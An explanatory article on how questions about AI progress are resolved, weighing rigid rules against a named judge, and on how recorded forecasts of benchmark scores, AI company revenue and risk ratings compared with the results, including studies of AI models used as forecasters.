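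Settling a contract at its last price affects a trader's profit more than it affects the forecast. Someone who thinks a contract is worth 80 cents and buys it for 60 expects to make 20 cents. If there is a 25% chance that the platform will settle at a last price of 60 cents, the expected profit falls to 15 cents. The trader still wants to buy, but has less reason to spend time finding mispriced contracts.

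Some questions name a judge in advance. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, a play-money market based on AI Digest's survey for 2026, gives the final decision to Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. If METR releases a clear successor to its current task set, with tasks about as difficult at the same length, the market will resolve on the new version.

After METR's November update, Lifland may have to decide whether the new tasks are comparable. A forecaster should estimate the doubling time on both versions and weight each estimate by the chance that Lifland uses that version. In a comment on the market, one trader calculated that if METR stopped publishing after its result for Claude Opus 4.6, the market could still resolve from the models already measured, at 3.7 months. A question that uses a formula based on a year of data can therefore still resolve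 if its source stops publishing, but a question about the latest score might not.

Cotra faced the same problem when she forecast a METR horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026. In Planned Obsolescence, she acknowledged that METR would need new tasks to measure a horizon that long and that these would change what it measured, but she chose not to think too hard about it. That may be sensible in a personal forecast, but if money or a public ranking were at stake, somebody would have to decide whether the new measure was close enough to the old one.

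### Rigid rules or the question's intent

The case for rigid rules is that everyone can work out in advance what counts. Forecasters can focus on the AI systems without having to predict a judge's opinion, and people who lose have less reason to suspect favouritism. Steptoe advises market operators to define their key terms, name the evidence they will use, test their contracts against unusual cases and limit their own discretion. Metaculus gives similar advice to question writers and normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve.

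But a rigid rule can resolve a question clearly without measuring what the question was meant to measure. If a market on the best AI system resolves by alphabetical order, the result is easy to verify but isn't evidence of which system is better. Rigid rules also fail when the people who wrote them didn't foresee a change, as with the persuasion category. Such changes become more likely over longer periods.

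Judging by intent can keep a question useful after its details change. For the survey's CBRN result, for example, the organisers could still ask whether a model gave the kind of help the old category was about. Cotra allows for this in some of her predictions, such as whether an AI system could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. Where a direct test would be too expensive, she plans to rely on friends who understand current AI capabilities well.

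The drawback is that the forecast depends partly on the judge. Lifland was in charge of resolutions and scoring for the 2025 survey, so he agreed to stay anonymous on its leaderboard, as he explains in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Anonymity limited how much a generous ruling could help his reputation, but forecasters still had to trust his judgement.

The two approaches can also give different answers about the same system. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* concerns a more demanding Metaculus question about general AI. When that question resolves, the market's creator will decide whether the system that met the criteria counts as AGI. Traders gave a 76% chance that it wouldn't. They bet very little play money, so the number is weak evidence, but it is a direct forecast of whether the criteria will fail to identify what they were meant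 to identify.

Rigid rules seem better for a market that closes within a few months and uses a stable source, because the definition has little time to become obsolete. A successor clause and a named judge are probably worth the loss of certainty for a question that runs for years or depends on a company's own categories. Stating the default harness or setting in the rules also helps, so that the judge decides only the cases nobody anticipated.

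Sempere recommends another approach for concepts that are too vague for one question. Forecasters answer several overlapping questions and combine the answers into an index, rather than search for a perfect definition. He takes this idea from *Future Indices*, a report by the research group CSET. The Metaculus guidelines similarly replace the question of whether the United States will decline as a world power with separate questions about its rank in total output, the dollar's role as a reserve currency and the size of the national debt.

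Forecasters could do the same for persuasive AI. One question might be whether OpenAI reports a High score, another whether a rival company reports a comparable risk, and a third whether a controlled trial finds a model more persuasive than human experts. With invented forecasts of 40%, 20% and 70%, the average is 43%. If OpenAI removes its persuasion category, voiding the first question, the other two still average 45%.

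The 43% is the expected share of the questions that will resolve Yes, not the probability that AI has become dangerously persuasive. Somebody still has to choose the questions and their weights. The answers will also tend to agree, so three Yes results are weaker evidence than three independent ones would be. Sempere adds that writing several questions takes more work, that forecasters can find near-duplicates dull, and that some ideas, such as AI "disempowering humanity", remain ambiguous no matter how many questions are asked.

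## How forecasts of AI milestones have turned out

Few people have recorded forecasts of benchmark scores and then checked them against the results. AI Digest's survey for 2025 is the most complete record, and it is detailed enough to trace most of the errors to a particular part of the forecast.

### Steinhardt's contest of 2021

In 2021, Steinhardt organised a contest with cash prizes in which forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks. These were their combined forecasts for 30 June 2022, the earliest deadline:

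| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 with images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| Something Something V2 (short video clips) | 73.0% | 75.3% |

The forecasters expected the MATH record to nearly double from about 7%, but it rose about sevenfold. Google published the 50.3% result on the day of the deadline. If Google had published it a day later, it would not have counted, and the forecast would have looked much better. Progress on the altered images, however, was slower than the forecasters expected.

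### The AI Digest survey of 2025

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 forecasters answered AI Digest's survey. They predicted where scores on five benchmarks, OpenAI's risk ratings, AI companies' revenue and public concern about technology would stand at the end of 2025. AI Digest recruited most of the forecasters through X and its newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Cotra came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks near the top of forecasting contests, came 14th.

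Half of the group thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

| Benchmark | Score when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
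| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, or 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1. There are two "after o3" entries because OpenAI announced o3, which had much higher scores, while the survey was open.

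The median forecasts were far more accurate than an assumption of no change. On the four percentage benchmarks, they missed by an average of 10 points, compared with 30 points for assuming that scores would stay all year where they were after o3's announcement. Four of the five results were above the median forecast, which is weak evidence of bias. If each result were equally likely to fall on either side, independently of the others, at least four of the five would fall on the same side 37.5% of the time.

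### Errors in the starting score

The forecasters overestimated the top score on SWE-bench Verified. Some argued that reasoning models were well suited to programming, that laboratories worked hard on this benchmark, and that scores usually rise quickly once they pass the middle of the range. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and is slightly puzzled that the score didn't get closer to 90%.

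The choice of starting score may explain part of the error. Binksmith and colleagues did not count o3's 71.7%, because OpenAI had taken the best of five attempts at each problem and the question allowed only one. The best score that counted in December 2024 was 62%. A forecaster who started from 71.7% and predicted 88% expected a gain of 1.06 in log-odds. The same gain from 62% would have given a forecast of 82.5%, within two points of the result. This can't explain every forecast, since some forecasters answered before the announcement and others still started from 55% after it.

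The highest achievable score on the benchmark may also have been lower than the forecasters thought. Epoch AI doubted this, citing estimates that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, but OpenAI's later audit found faulty tests in about 16%. Pimpale and colleagues' trend-based forecast of 87% was also too high, which is consistent with a lower maximum.

The forecast for Cybench had the largest error, 20 points too low, and an out-of-date score again explains part of it. The survey's organisers told forecasters that the best score was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. The forecast of 62% implied a gain of 1.11 in log-odds from 35%, and the same gain from 45% would have given 71%. About nine of the 20 points therefore come from the starting score, and the other 11 from expecting too little progress.

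The forecasters' written reasons suggest why their forecasts were too low. Some said the tasks were hard but did not extrapolate the trend in scores. Many also thought laboratories would avoid publishing high scores, because strong results on a cybersecurity benchmark would attract scrutiny. They were right to consider this, since a score counts only if someone publishes it, but they gave it too much weight.

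### A good median from two wrong groups

The 40% median forecast for FrontierMath was very close to the eventual result because it combined two groups that missed in opposite directions. The median forecast made before o3's announcement was about 30 points too low, and the median made after it was about 10 points too high. The earlier group's forecast for the end of 2025 had already been exceeded before 2024 ended.

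The later group probably overreacted to one jump, from 2% to 24% within weeks of the benchmark's release. The 24% was also an estimate from OpenAI's own evaluation, but the question was resolved using Epoch AI's, where o3 never scored above 18.7%. Epoch AI's analyst made a similar mistake in May 2025, predicting that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year.

### Results that moved or covered fewer tasks

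When Epoch AI first published the survey results, it gave the best OSWorld score as 66.3%. It later corrected this to 72.6%, which doubled the median forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. If the survey had instead asked whether AI would match computer science students, who had completed 72.4% of the original tasks, the correction would have changed the answer from No to Yes.

Even the corrected score is hard to compare with the students' score or the initial 24.5%. In July 2025, OSWorld's maintainers changed most of the tasks. They later changed another 10% of the instructions, and about a tenth of the tasks use live web pages, which can change. Some of the rise from 24.5% to 72.6% may come from changes in the benchmark.

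The RE-Bench result of 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's score on only five of the seven tasks the question asked about. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, but nobody had tested them. A few forecasts were impossible because they exceeded 1.82, the average of the highest achievable scores on the seven tasks.

### Splitting the revenue error

For the revenue question, forecasters predicted the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times as much.

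The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but its number for OpenAI was from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at about $0.9 billion, for a total of $6.4 billion. The error is the product of two factors:

out-of-date start: 6.4/4.7 = 1.36;

underestimated growth: (30.4/6.4)/(16/4.7) = 4.75/3.40 = 1.40.

The old starting figure and the low growth forecast therefore contributed almost equally. The $6.4 billion excludes xAI, which had about $0.1 billion. Including xAI makes the two factors 1.38 and 1.37.

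A current starting figure would have helped, but many forecasters expected revenue to grow two- or threefold, and even threefold growth from $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. A few people may have forecast total revenue for the year instead, though only two of the 33 written explanations clearly show this. The survey quoted OpenAI's projection of $11.6 billion in total revenue for 2025, which may have made $16 billion for all three companies seem reasonable.

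### Risk ratings and public concern

Three of the four questions about OpenAI's risk ratings resolved Yes, and the fourth, on persuasion, was not resolved. The median forecasts for those three were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats). Their mean Brier score is 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.250 from answering 50% every time. Without the CBRN question, which the organisers had at one point planned not to score, the mean is 0.141, so whether the group appears to have any skill on these questions depends on whether that one is counted.

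A model could reach the High level for CBRN either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by helping someone with basic training create a known one. Many forecasters argued that a new kind of threat was unlikely, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But they wrongly doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help.

Forecasters expected public concern to rise more than it did. They predicted the share of people who would name computers or advancing technology in Gallup's poll on the most important problem facing the United States. That share had been about 0.4%. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%.

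### How well the forecasters judged their uncertainty

Some forecasters also gave 80% intervals, which should contain the result about 80% of the time. On the five benchmarks, 557 of 684 intervals (81%) contained the result. The share ranged from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. For revenue, it was only 58%.

The 81% is encouraging, but it is based on only five results. If the final Cybench score had been 65%, many more intervals would have contained it, without anyone's judgement being better. Also, only a minority of forecasters, between 111 and 149 per question, chose to give intervals.

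### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and superforecasters, has also recorded forecasts that were too low. The median forecast for the score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, was 14%, and a model later scored 33%. But the benchmark's problem sets change over time, so the forecast and the score may not be for the same problems.

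The institute's panels also forecast METR's 80% time horizon, with medians between 3 and 3.5 hours for the end of 2026. METR's estimate had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May. Naam gives four hours for the same measure, which would be above all of the medians. If the horizon doubled every four months after May, it would be about 12 hours at the end of the year. Even if it doubled every seven months, it would be between six and seven hours.

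The medians were almost certainly too low, unless progress nearly stopped. The size of the error is less certain because METR changed its tasks in November, so the year-end estimate may not be comparable with the one from May.

### Why these results are weak evidence

Hundreds of people answered each question in the 2025 survey, but each question has only one result, and the results are related. When OpenAI announced o3, the reported scores on programming and mathematics jumped together. If every pair of n results has a correlation of ρ, their average is about as informative as the average of

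n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With an invented correlation of 0.5, five benchmarks are worth 5/3, or fewer than two independent tests.

Forecasters can also score well by gambling when questions are related. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a set of questions about US politics that mostly depend on who wins the next election. A forecaster who picks one candidate and answers every question as if that candidate had won will do extremely well half of the time. Someone could gamble the same way in an AI survey by assuming fast progress on every question, so the winner of a single survey may have made a bold guess that happened to be right.

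The forecasters chose to take part, and many already followed people who write about AI risk, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how other groups would have done. Within the group, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did slightly worse on the benchmark questions than people who expected them later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

Neither the survey nor the contest tested whether people forecast better when they estimate the starting score, the expected progress and the chance of a revision separately. Bosse and colleagues' experiment with subquestions is the closest test, but it covered general news questions and its result was uncertain. Dividing an error into these parts afterwards is also much easier than avoiding it. Knowing that Cybench finished at 82% makes the missing 45% score seem more important than it would have in December 2024.

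### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now do much of the research for a forecast. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) gave eight models 287 questions about events after 1 July 2026 and let them search only material published before that date. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a Brier score of about 0.173. On the 54 questions that also had a Polymarket price, six of the eight models did about as well as the market. But many of those markets were small, and half of the 33 questions taken directly from Polymarket had less than about $10,400 in trading.

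The questions covered subjects such as company earnings, sport and the weather, so the study doesn't show how well these models forecast benchmark scores. It is more relevant to forecasting whether a company will release a model in time. Searching helped most on the technology questions, which were often about whether an announced event would happen on schedule.

Searching can also lead a model to trust a specific rumour over an official statement, as happened in one case the researchers traced. The models had to forecast whether India's space agency would carry out a planned uncrewed test flight by 15 September. With web search alone, four models put the chance between 50% and 75%. Two cited a launch window from social media, even though the head of the programme had more recently said the flight would happen at the end of 2026 or later. The flight did not take place by the deadline. A forecaster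 who relies on an AI system for release dates should check whether it is repeating a rumour.

There is less evidence on thresholds, and it is harder to interpret. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned 4,760 scientific advances and benchmark results into questions for six models. They based yes/no questions on real results, for which the answer is Yes, then changed a detail or raised a threshold to make versions for which the answer is No. When both versions counted equally, GPT-5.4 got 49.1% right and the best model got 52.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

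One question was whether any AI system would score at least 90% on Aider Polyglot, a code-editing benchmark, by June 2025. The correct answer was No. GPT-5.4, with unrestricted web search, found scores of about 85% but answered Yes, reasoning that given the pace of improvement, a system had probably passed 90%.

Wu and colleagues count this as overconfident extrapolation. The model also estimated what had probably happened when it should have checked, since the deadline had already passed and its training data ran to August 2025. The same answer might have been reasonable as a forecast made before the deadline. The model answered only "Yes", which could mean 55% or 95% confidence.

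The models also tended to predict advances too late. GPT-5.4's median error was 6.5 months, and GPT-4o's was 26. But the test included only advances that had happened by March 2026, so a model that reasonably allowed for later dates could only err by predicting too late. Paleka and colleagues warn that questions about the past can have this problem. If someone in 2025 tests a forecaster on whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100, the answer must be No, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

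Questions about the real future avoid this problem, and Wu and colleagues asked a few. In April 2026, the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a version of OSWorld, was 79.6%, and they asked the six models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than all six models had predicted.
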